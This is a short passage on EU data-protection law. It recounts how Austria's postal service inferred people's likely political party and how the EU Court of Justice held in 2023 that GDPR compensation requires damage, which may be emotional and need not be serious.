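EU law comes closer to accepting that claim. Austria's postal service used demographic statistics to estimate which political party people were likely to favor, much as Tim did with Jones's truck. One man was upset to learn that it had linked him to a party, though it had not shared the estimate with anyone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a breach of the GDPR doesn't by itself entitle someone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, but the damage can be emotional and need not be serious. The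 man could therefore ask an Austrian court to compensate him for his distress, though he felt it only because he had found out about the estimate.
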